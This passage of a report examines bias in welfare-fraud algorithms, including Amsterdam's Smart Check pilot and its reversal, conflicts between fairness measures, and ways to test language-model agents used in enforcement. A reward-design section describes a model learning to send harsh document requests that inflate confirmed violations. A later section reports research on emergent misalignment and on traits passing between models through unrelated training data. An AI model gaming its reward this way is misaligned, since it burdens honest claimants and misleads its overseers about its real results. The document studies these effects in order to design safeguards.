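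A small reserve of random checks also takes a long time to produce enough data for a fairness test. If Rotterdam had reserved a tenth of 1,500 investigations a year for random checks, it would have needed 12 years to collect the 1,800 required to distinguish a violation rate of 15 percent from one of 20 percent.

### Keeping a correction fair over time

A corrected model decides who is checked next, so its own choices shape the evidence about whether the correction still works. Valdrighi and colleagues propose filling the gaps by predicting an outcome for each unchecked person and combining these predictions with the recorded outcomes. For the difference between two groups' violation rates, this gives

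estimated gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that nobody checked and e is how far the predictions overstate violations among those people. Suppose 90 percent of each group goes unchecked. If the predictions are right on average for one group and 5 points too high for the other, the estimate is off by 4.5 points, which could invent a gap or hide a real one.

The true gap stays within a chosen limit if the estimated gap and the error term are each below half that limit. Nobody can observe the error term directly, so the method estimates it from people whom earlier versions of the model selected, and it favors decisions that add variety to that group. In partly simulated tests, the method was about as fair as a system with access to every true outcome. However, it assumes that selection depends only on recorded information.

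*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) studies lending and reserves 2, 5 or 10 percent of each quarter's decisions for cases where the model's predictions are uncertain. A model can learn more quickly from these cases than from random ones. But they are not a random sample, so an agency that used them would still need its random checks.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used several of these corrections and then tested the result on real applicants. The city began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, a caseworker screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare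 AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to take over the screening so that investigators would examine fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each feature and adds the effects together, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and postcode.

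Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy," while staff had flagged only about 7 percent of the population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Among those the city consulted, its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The team dropped age and some other variables in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

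#### The first model and its correction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the total number of people in that group. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

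The share was 30 percent higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one, and 14 percent higher for men than for women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few agencies do before deploying a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

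The team then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse for cases that did not merit investigation. On the same test applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

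Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents fared relatively worse after the correction, though the first model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

#### Why fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model.

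| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes.

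The figures also show each group's recorded base rate, meaning the share labelled investigation worthy. The false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides them by people who did not merit investigation. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion who did not merit investigation, which is 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40 percent, of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86, or 53 percent, of Dutch applicants. The recorded base rates were therefore about 60 and 47 percent. Both are so far above the 7 percent whom staff flagged that the figures probably describe cases already selected for investigation, not ordinary applicants.

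The measures are linked by

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [w / (1 − w)] × c

where b is the base rate, w the share of flags that are wrong and c the share of investigation-worthy cases that the model catches. Suppose developers made a third of flags wrong in both groups and caught half of the worthy cases in both. With base rates of 60 and 47 percent, the false positive rates would still be 37 and 22 percent. The three measures based on wrong flags could all agree only if the base rates were equal or the model never wrongly flagged anyone. Even a perfect model would flag 60 percent of one group and 47 percent of the other.

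Some of these measures can improve together, however. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow the gaps in both flags and false positives. It would probably widen the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, since the remaining flags would be those with the highest scores. The city's choice of measure also affected how serious the problem looked. The false positive share was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, but the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

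This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that the true base rate was 47 percent in both groups, and that investigators had wrongly labelled another 13 percent of non-Dutch applicants as investigation worthy. If the model flagged those people as often as it flagged others with the label, about 47 percent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40 percent for Dutch applicants. The one measure that had seemed to favour non-Dutch applicants would then show bias against them, as the other measures did. The mathematical conflict is real, but the city could not know how much of it applied to its applicants without better labels.

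### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, dates its start to April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. An investigator then decided whether each flagged application merited investigation, and staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged.

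The bias reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations rose, although the aim was to reduce them, and investigators found problems about as often as before.

The account on the city's platform is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on the numbers because it analysed counts the city supplied for each group, whereas the platform gives none. The comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts, because the model had replaced their screening and nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

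#### Explaining the reversal

Chance could account for some of the pilot's result. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A share 22 percent higher among women would mean that the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men and the share among women was still 22 percent higher, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The city had also gone ahead because the reweighted model looked fair on one set of past applications, and some of that result may have been luck.

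The applicants may also have changed. The test applications were more than a year old when the pilot began, and weights that balance one year's applicants can overcorrect for the next year's. The city could check for this without labels by comparing the features and scores of the test and pilot applications.

The threshold probably explains why investigations rose. Lighthouse Reports concluded that it was too low, since cases that merited investigation were far more common in the training data than among applicants. If half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7 percent of applications do, a score of 0.56 means about a 9 percent chance that an application merits investigation. The 7 percent is the staff's figure, and nobody established that it was the true rate. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but a threshold that was too low for everyone does not by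 itself explain why the groups changed places.

The labels are harder to rule out. Under the first model, flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and both the caseworkers and the pilot model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. Investigators who found fault more readily in non-Dutch files would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in applicants' error rates. The outcomes also came from different conditions, since the earlier reinvestigations had no consequences for applicants and those in the pilot did. Independent second reviews of the same files, with nationality hidden, could help separate these possibilities.

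The most likely causes of the reversal seem to be a change in who applied and unreliable labels, and chance probably made it look larger or smaller than it was. Nobody can be more certain, partly because the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split between training and test data.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Its manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to test for about another year.

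De Zwart thinks the case shows that careful work can still fail. The city had tested for bias, assessed the effect on human rights and trained staff not to rely too much on the model, but he thought it had continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The preparation also made the city more confident than the evidence justified. Before the pilot, it told the public in the Algorithm Register's entry for *Researchworthiness* that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those statements were still in the entry in September 2025, which listed the model as "out of use".

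The pilot was also useful because it revealed problems that tests on old applications had missed. The city stopped after a few months, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for about four years. But real applicants still went through the extra investigations, and a silent trial, in which the model scored applications without affecting how they were handled, might have revealed much of the problem first.

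Both lessons seem right, but neither shows that stopping made the process fairer. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was "a bit like no decision". De Zwart replied, in his advice to the city, that the model had not proved useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. That is a strong argument against this model, but it does not address the caseworkers' bias.

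### Stopping conditions

The alderman stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot can provide that certainty, so requiring it either always ends a project or leaves the decision to politics. A workable condition specifies what to measure, the acceptable limit and how much evidence is required.

An agency can calculate in advance how many people its pilot needs. To detect a gap between wrongly flagging 10 percent of men and 12.2 percent of women, the same 22 percent relative difference as in Amsterdam's pilot, it needs about 3,200 people in each group. That makes about 6,400 people in total, four times the number of applications in Amsterdam's pilot. If a city expects only 1,600 applications, it should extend the pilot or state beforehand that it can detect only larger gaps.

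The limits below are examples for a welfare pilot, and each agency would have to justify its own.

| Reason to stop | Example of a condition |
|---|---|
| Unequal burden | One group's false positive share is more than 1.25 times another's, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| No benefit | After 1,000 checks, precision is no higher than among applications that staff screened in the same months |
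| More checks than before | The model sends more than 8 percent of applications to investigators, where staff sent 7 percent |
| Serious harm | A wrongful check leaves someone without money for rent or food, which pauses the pilot the same day |
| Changed applicants | The mix of applicants or scores moves outside a range set from the test data |
| No clear answer | The pilot reaches its end date with too few cases, and continuing requires a new decision |

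The false positive share suits the first condition because calculating it requires outcomes only for people the model flagged. The second condition requires the agency to randomly assign some applications to staff throughout the pilot, which would also have given Amsterdam a fair comparison.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that nobody can expect equal rates between groups after only a few decisions, and studies a rule that tests the gap each time a fixed number of decisions has passed. But if a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises to about 14 percent when the agency runs it five times as the data builds up. The plan should therefore fix the number of reviews and set a stricter threshold for each.

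Someone also has to act on the pilot's result. According to GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026), half of the 24 US federal agencies it surveyed in 2023 did not regularly make changes based on evaluations of their anti-fraud work. The plan should name an official outside the project team who can end the pilot, and require anyone who overrules a condition to give written reasons.

An agency should also check the decision process it uses after the pilot. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. An agency could keep drawing random samples of its caseworkers' decisions and hold them to the same limits it set for the model.

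## What language models take over from case files

Amsterdam's model turned 15 facts about an applicant into one number. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads and writes text, so an agency can train it on whole files of case notes, interview reports and decision letters. Developers usually start with a general model already trained on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the agency's documents.

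During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word of a document from everything before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(word t | case file, words 1 to t − 1)

where the sum runs over every word the officials wrote. A risk score learns from one label per case. A 400-word decision letter supplies 400 words to predict, and the verdict may take up three of them. Most of the training therefore concerns how officials explained themselves, what they raised first and how they addressed the person.

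Suppose Michigan had fine-tuned a language model on fraud letters that used "you did not return the questionnaire" as grounds for "you knowingly misled the agency". A risk score would only flag people who miss letters, but a language model could learn to make the same inference and write a fluent finding based on it, perhaps in a different benefit programme.

A language model can also learn from case notes which documents to request from different claimants. If officials always asked self-employed claimants for a year of bank statements and employees for one payslip, a model that continues their notes will suggest the same requests. A year of statements gives officials many more chances to find an error, so they would keep finding more violations among the self-employed.

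The reasons in a letter may also differ from the official's actual reasons. An official who distrusted a claimant because of their manner might write only about missing receipts. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) cites research finding that judges' personal characteristics, which should be irrelevant, strongly predicted asylum decisions. A model fine-tuned on such decisions would learn to give acceptable legal reasons for outcomes that depended partly on who the judge was.

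### Imitation and reward

Fine-tuning on officials' text trains a model to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries out answers or actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring answers or actions more likely. An agency could reward confirmed violations or recovered money.

Recorded violations can differ widely from actual ones, as a hypothetical example shows. An agency writes to 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom have a violation. It can ask for one specific document or for twelve documents within ten days, and it records anyone who doesn't reply as a violator.

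| | One document | Twelve documents |
|---|---|---|
| Violators found | 80 | 90 |
| Honest people recorded as violators | 20 | 200 |
| Confirmed violations | 100 | 290 |
| Precision | 80% | 31% |

A model that imitates officials would send the long request about as often as they did. A model rewarded for confirmed violations would learn to send it every time, even if officials had rarely used it, because it earns almost three times the reward of the short request. Subtracting findings reversed on appeal would not help much. If a quarter of the people wrongly recorded as violators appealed and won, the long request would still score 240 and the short one 95. The short request would score higher only if the agency deducted more than four points per reversal.

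Official definitions can skew the reward used to train a model. *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas's testimony to Congress as GAO's chief scientist, explains that US agencies must count a payment as improper in their estimates if missing documents prevent them from telling whether it was proper. Fraud, by contrast, is determined by the courts or another form of adjudication. An agency that based its reward on the first definition would be rewarding the model for finding missing paperwork. A reward for recovered money favours large debts and people who pay without contesting them, and it gives no credit for finding that the agency owes someone money.

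Unlike imitation, training with rewards can correct officials' unproductive habits. If auditors spent years questioning restaurants and found little, a model trained to imitate them would keep questioning restaurants. One trained with rewards could learn to stop, but only if the results are accurate and the model sometimes tries something else. Imitation mainly passes on how officials behaved, while reward mainly passes on what the agency counted as success. Developers often use imitation first and reward second, so a model could inherit both.

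Sometimes the reward comes from another model that grades the answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that such reward models often give lower scores to text in African American Language and are about 4 percent less accurate on it on average. An agency using a reward model would need to test both that model and the one being trained.

### Models trained on past decisions

There is little direct evidence about language models fine-tuned on enforcement files, and the closest studies concern courts. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) examined which words in 313 summaries of the facts most influenced a model trained to predict case outcomes. The German and French words for "victim" and the German for "threatened" were among those that shifted its predictions towards dismissal. The model was giving weight to a description of a person, though no rule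 required it to. This doesn't show that the court treats victims unfairly, since those words may simply be common in appeals that are weak for other reasons.

*FairLex* (2022), a set of fairness tests for models trained on legal texts, cites an earlier study of Chinese criminal cases that found severe gender gaps in how consistently models judged. That study used a much older type of neural network. *Pile of Law* (2022) describes training a model on paragraphs from US immigration opinions to predict when the court had replaced a person's name with a pseudonym. Using pseudonyms is a custom of the court rather than a verdict, and a model fine-tuned on an agency's letters could pick up similar customs even if no one made them a training target.

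Immigration appeals may be the best material for a direct test. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) collects 12,375 decisions from 2005 to 2026 by the office that hears appeals against refused US employment-based visa petitions. The office dismissed or rejected the appeal in 83.8 percent of them. A model fine-tuned on these texts would learn to predict dismissal. The selective-labels problem arises here too, in written decisions, because the collection leaves out petitions that officers approved and refusals that nobody appealed.

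The appeals office disagreed at least partly with the original officer in about 41 percent of the decisions, and the dataset includes almost 9,000 quoted criticisms of officers' reasoning. Some officers demanded evidence that the legal standard didn't require, and a model trained on the officers' refusals alone would learn those demands as normal practice. Reversal rates by office ranged from 36.0 percent for Vermont to 54.4 percent for California. These rates presumably include partial disagreements, because full reversals made up only 12 percent of all decisions. The offices may have handled different petitions, but an agency choosing training files would want to know why the appeals office disagreed with one office so much more often than another.

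Models trained on national registers show that administrative records can be used to predict a wide range of things about people. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) treated Danish records on more than six million people as sequences of events, much like words in a sentence, and predicted outcomes ranging from early death to personality traits. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) turned Dutch register data into written "books of life" and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to predict who would have a child. The model scored 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Neither study predicted enforcement decisions, so they show that the technique is available but not what a model would inherit from a fraud file.

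The hospital study *Write It Like You See It* (2022) is more applicable to case files. It removed explicit mentions of race from real nursing notes and simulated treatment decisions in which White patients received a treatment more often than Black patients. It then trained a simple word-counting model to predict the treatment from the notes. Differences in wording were enough for the model's recommendations to reproduce the racial gap. In one hospital's notes, for example, "difficult" helped to predict that a patient was Black. A caseworker's remarks about a claimant's attitude could carry disparities in past decisions into a model in the same way. Deleting names and nationality from case files before fine-tuning is unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

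### When narrow training changes other behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside the task it was trained for. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

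Later work suggests the effect is less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports inducing it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. For instance, the good and bad examples differed in length, which largely explained why a few good ones had seemed to cure the model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates also vary with the grader and the threshold.

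Researchers disagree about the cause, and the precautions an agency should take depend on which explanation is right. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona that the general model can already imitate. If so, a model trained on thousands of accusing letters might also become harsher when it answers routine questions about eligibility. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation, since a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted its behaviour afterwards.

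Another explanation is that the model picks up the intent the data implies. In a control run by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code did little damage when the user in the examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. By analogy, an agency could mark old files as examples of a repealed rule. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which three mitigations made bad behaviour rarer, yet it still appeared in response to particular prompts, some of them harmless. A model might behave well under the agency's standard instructions and revert to the old practice when a new file resembles an old one.

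These experiments deliberately used bad data. Most case files record lawful work, much of it correct, so the 40.7 percent figure does not indicate what an agency should expect. The results are still a reason to test a fine-tuned model on tasks outside enforcement, which takes little effort.

Traits can also pass between models through data that looks unrelated. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025), who call this subliminal learning, made one model favor owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists also came to favor owls. This worked when both models came from the same base model and generally failed when they did not. An agency could face this risk if it trained a model on synthetic case files to protect claimants' privacy. If an older model trained on biased decisions wrote those files, removing every mention of a group might not remove the bias. Using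 a different base model for the new model is a sensible precaution, and the provenance record should name any model that wrote training text.

### Judgements that change with dialect

A general model already has biases before it is trained on case files. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Abdullah and Orji (2026) recount in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* that most of the models linked the dialect with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt stated race, the models' associations were more favourable. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback reduced the hidden prejudice.

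Newer models still reproduce racial stereotypes. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports tests of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about matched texts.

| Judgement | Change when the text is in African American English | Models showing it |
|---|---|---|
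| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated writer | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |

The figures are percentage points of "yes" answers. The result for intelligence can't be defended as a judgement about office conventions, as the first row might be. The study used only 35 pairs of texts, so the exact figures could change with other material, but the agreement between models is striking.

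Törnberg also changed only the names in a separate set of texts. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable, perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid the best-known form of bias. An agency that ran a paired-file test that varied only the names could conclude that its model favours minorities and miss the much larger effect of how people write.

Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models on housing judgements and found that all of them penalised African American English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models favoured Nigerian Standard English over the American standard when screening tenants, but not when choosing roommates. So the prestige of a dialect seems to matter as well as the speaker's origin. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the sentences may be somewhat stereotyped.

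*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between dialects when models compared two texts directly than when they rated each alone. Fine-tuning a model to give matched texts equal scores reduced the gap on some traits, but less reliably in direct comparisons. An agency that asks a model which of two claimants' statements is more credible is using direct comparison, the riskier format.

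None of these studies used benefit claims or tax letters. The results probably transfer best to statements in people's own words, such as an explanation of why a form was late, and least to fields that hold only dates and amounts.

### Advice to call the police

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), by Jain and co-authors, showed home-security videos to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. The models sometimes recommended calling the police after stating that no crime had occurred. Their advice did not vary with the skin tone of the person filmed, but it varied with the demographics of the neighbourhood, which the prompts never mentioned. This variation surprised the researchers, and it is hard to say which visual clues were responsible.

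In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model read transcripts of emergency calls and assigned each call one of five priority levels defined in the prompt. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin that differed only in a person's religious appearance, gender or race, and collected 19,800 answers.

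The change moved the priority by an average of 0.015 levels in six pairs, all describing violence in progress, and by 0.207 in the other nine, where the definitions left room for judgement. Every shift of half a level or more was in those nine. The researchers seem to have noticed the split in the results before testing it, which makes their significance figures weaker evidence, but a fourteenfold difference is hard to dismiss.

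Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about him leaving a bag at a subway station but, on average, lowered the priority of a call about him loitering near a monument. In English, Claude lowered the loitering call by 1.667 levels. A single stereotype copied from police records would be unlikely to produce both results. Some models may be overcorrecting, as Törnberg suspects they do with names.

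### What agencies use in 2026

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is piloting an AI agent for possible fraud cases, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). Separate machine-learning models flag the returns. The agent would then read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, "build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. IRS official Jim Clifford called this rote work and said people would still make the judgements.

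The IRS is under pressure to move quickly on AI. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the agency cut more than a quarter of its staff last year and that its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 hires. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that an inspector general's review found no testing documentation for four of the five AI uses it examined. The agency agreed to the recommended changes.

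Afsharrad notes that US immigration authorities have acknowledged using AI tools in deciding cases. The Dutch employment and benefits agency UWV worked with researchers on *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which tested language models for bias in decisions and summaries. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes the use of Microsoft's Copilot and Truleo, an American product, to summarise incident reports. Truleo also "recommended investigative next steps", according to a testimonial for the product.

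Published accounts of these tools do not show whether any agency trained them on its own past decisions. Anyone approving such a tool should ask the supplier in writing whether this happened, and whether the agency's files will later be used as training data.

A language model that never trained on case files can still pass on what is in a file it reads. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that if an officer's statement contains victim-blaming language, a model's output may repeat it. A summary can also leave out the sentence that explains a late reply, so the employee who decides the case may see only a version that supports a finding. Telling the model to "build a case" encourages such a version. *MIRAGE* (2026) includes a suitable test, in which a model summarises a refugee claim in 100 words for the deciding officer and only the applicant's name changes.

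### A general model with the current rules

If most agencies use general models, those models may depend less on old decisions than the risk scores described earlier, which can keep applying a rule after it is repealed. A general model that receives the rules with each case can follow a new rule the day it takes effect, and an official can read the rules it was given.

The dispatch test supports this argument where the rules determine the answer. General models are also good at extracting stated facts. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), two models read 555 Canadian refugee decisions and disagreed about the outcome of only one. Both could have misread other decisions in the same way, and finding the outcome in a written decision is much easier than deciding the case. Still, the result suggests that a general model could help recover selection channels from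 old files.

The argument is weaker for judgement calls, which include many of the decisions that hurt people most. Deciding whether someone "knowingly" misled an agency is more like judging the case of the man at the monument than identifying a stabbing in progress. Without a clear rule, the model relies on what it learned from general text, including its associations with dialect.

The text used to train general language models may include past decisions. *Pile of Law*, for example, is a public collection of 256 gigabytes of legal text, including immigration opinions, that developers can use for this training. Agencies can also introduce old decisions by pasting a few into the prompt as examples of good work. Current rules define a violation but don't indicate which of 100,000 claims to check. The IRS's AI agent will see only returns that other models have flagged, so it cannot correct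 the choice of whose returns to open, however fairly it reads them.

Afsharrad's dataset could be used to check the argument. In December 2016 a new legal test replaced the old one for one type of visa petition, and the dataset has 1,280 decisions under the old test and 3,484 under the new one. Researchers could fine-tune one model on the old decisions, give an untuned model the new legal test, and compare the two on later cases. They would first have to delete the opening paragraph of each decision, because recent decisions state the outcome there.

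## Testing an agent before it is allowed to act

An agent can make correct findings on every file it opens and still continue an old enforcement priority, because it also chooses which files to open, what to request and when to stop. A benefits agent might open twice as many files on tenants as on homeowners, and ask only the tenants for a year of bank statements. If each of its findings were correct, it would pass a test that compares findings with the facts, even though tenants faced most of the checks.

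The tests below start with old files and end with real claimants. Agencies already use parts of some of these tests, but the full sequence is a proposal. Ready-made benchmarks are unlikely to replace it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) collected 1,312 papers and classified them by criteria including realism, relevance to the public sector and fairness. Human annotators judged that 23.5 percent of the papers they labelled met the public-sector criterion and 8.8 percent met the fairness criterion. They agreed with each other least about fairness.

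### Writing down what to look for

Before running the agent, testers should read the provenance record and list the priorities the agent could have inherited. An agency with Michigan's history would list treating unanswered letters as lies, and a tax authority might list a preference for pursuing overclaimed credits.

Testers should turn each entry into a prediction that a test could contradict, such as "the agent requests more documents from self-employed people than from employees with the same discrepancy". Writing the predictions before testing also protects against chance findings. Testers who make 40 comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about two apparent differences even if the agent treats everyone alike.

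The list cannot include a priority that nobody recorded or remembers. If a supplier will not disclose the model's training data, the agency can still list its own past priorities but will not know which of them the data reflects.

### Replaying random checks

Next, testers give the agent cases that officials once checked at random, with each file as it stood before the check. They can then compare false positives and missed violations between groups, as with a risk score. They should also log what the agent requests and when it stops, and run each file several times, since the agent may handle the same file differently each time.

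Replays work less well once the agent starts asking questions, because it may request a document that the official never asked for, and nobody knows what the claimant would have sent. Testers can count such requests by group, but if they invent the replies, the rest of the run is a simulation. A replay is therefore good evidence about whom the agent chooses to investigate, but weaker evidence about how those investigations would end.

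### Paired-file tests

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a paired-file test for language models in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023).

1. A language model suggested 96 topics for decisions and wrote a question about each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. "Yes" was always the answer that helped the person.
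2. The researchers discarded 26 unsuitable questions. The remaining 70 included decisions on welfare benefits, public housing and parole.
3. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. A second version stated age but signalled race and gender through names.
4. They recorded the probability p that the model would answer "yes", and compared it with the probability for a white man of 60.

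The resulting discrimination score is, in its simplest form, the average over all questions of

log[p / (1 − p)] for the person described − log[p / (1 − p)] for a white man of 60

A score of zero means no difference, and a score of +1.0 means that a 50 percent chance of "yes" rises to 73 percent. Claude 2.0, the model tested, favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Several changes to the prompt greatly reduced the differences, including adding a statement that discrimination is illegal.

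#### Comparing a swap with a harmless edit

Language models can change their answers after any edit, even one that doesn't change the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent when they only paraphrased a sentence.

They also ran the 70 decision questions on two Llama 3.1 models and compared each demographic change with a paraphrase that altered about as much of the text. On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the score by 1.00, but none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than its paraphrase on either model. A paired-file test therefore needs a paraphrase as a control, though this finding does not overturn the Claude 2.0 result, because the models differ.

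The paraphrasing control is not enough on its own, because the tests Yang and colleagues used on these questions measured how much the answers changed but not in which direction. Suppose testers run 1,000 pairs of files. Changing the claimant's background alters 60 decisions, 45 against the claimant and 15 in their favor. Paraphrasing also alters 60 decisions, 30 each way. Both edits change 6 percent of decisions, but only the first leaves the group worse off, by a net 30 decisions. An agency should therefore compare both how many decisions change and how many go each way.

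A test that swaps names needs a separate control for the names themselves. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency-department triage, swapped gender while keeping the name, and separately swapped one name for another from the same gender and racial group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If the second swap changes as many decisions as a swap between groups, the model may be reacting to particular names rather than to the groups.

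#### Testing what the agent requests

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) extended paired tests from models' answers to their requests for information. In hiring, lending and medical triage, it gave four models profiles that differed only in the name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. In one condition, the model could ask for one more piece of information before deciding.

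The tests showed no significant difference between groups in how often the models requested information. On the main model's hiring cases, the rate ranged from 8.3 percent for three of the groups to 16.7 percent for names suggesting Black women, but each group had only 60 observations. Detecting a difference of that size between independent groups would take about 240 cases in each, so the result is weak evidence that the models treat people equally. The model also decided without ever receiving the information, whereas an enforcement agent would get a reply, or no reply, and act on that.

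According to the same study, comparing many groups can exaggerate disparity. Even if names have no effect, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores averages about 2.25 times the gap between two runs of the same case. Morla and colleagues found a ratio of about 2.4 in an earlier draft and interpreted it as substantial disparity. Testers should compare the gap across six groups with the gap across six repeated runs.

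#### Deciding what to change

Changing only the name in a case leaves the person's language skills, address and past contact with officials unchanged. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, changes a set of protected attributes and proxies together, rescores each case and ranks the decisions by how far the score moved. On US census data, reviewing the top 5 percent of decisions found 55 percent of the cases in which someone had lost a favourable outcome because of these attributes, compared with 6 percent when reviewing by group membership.

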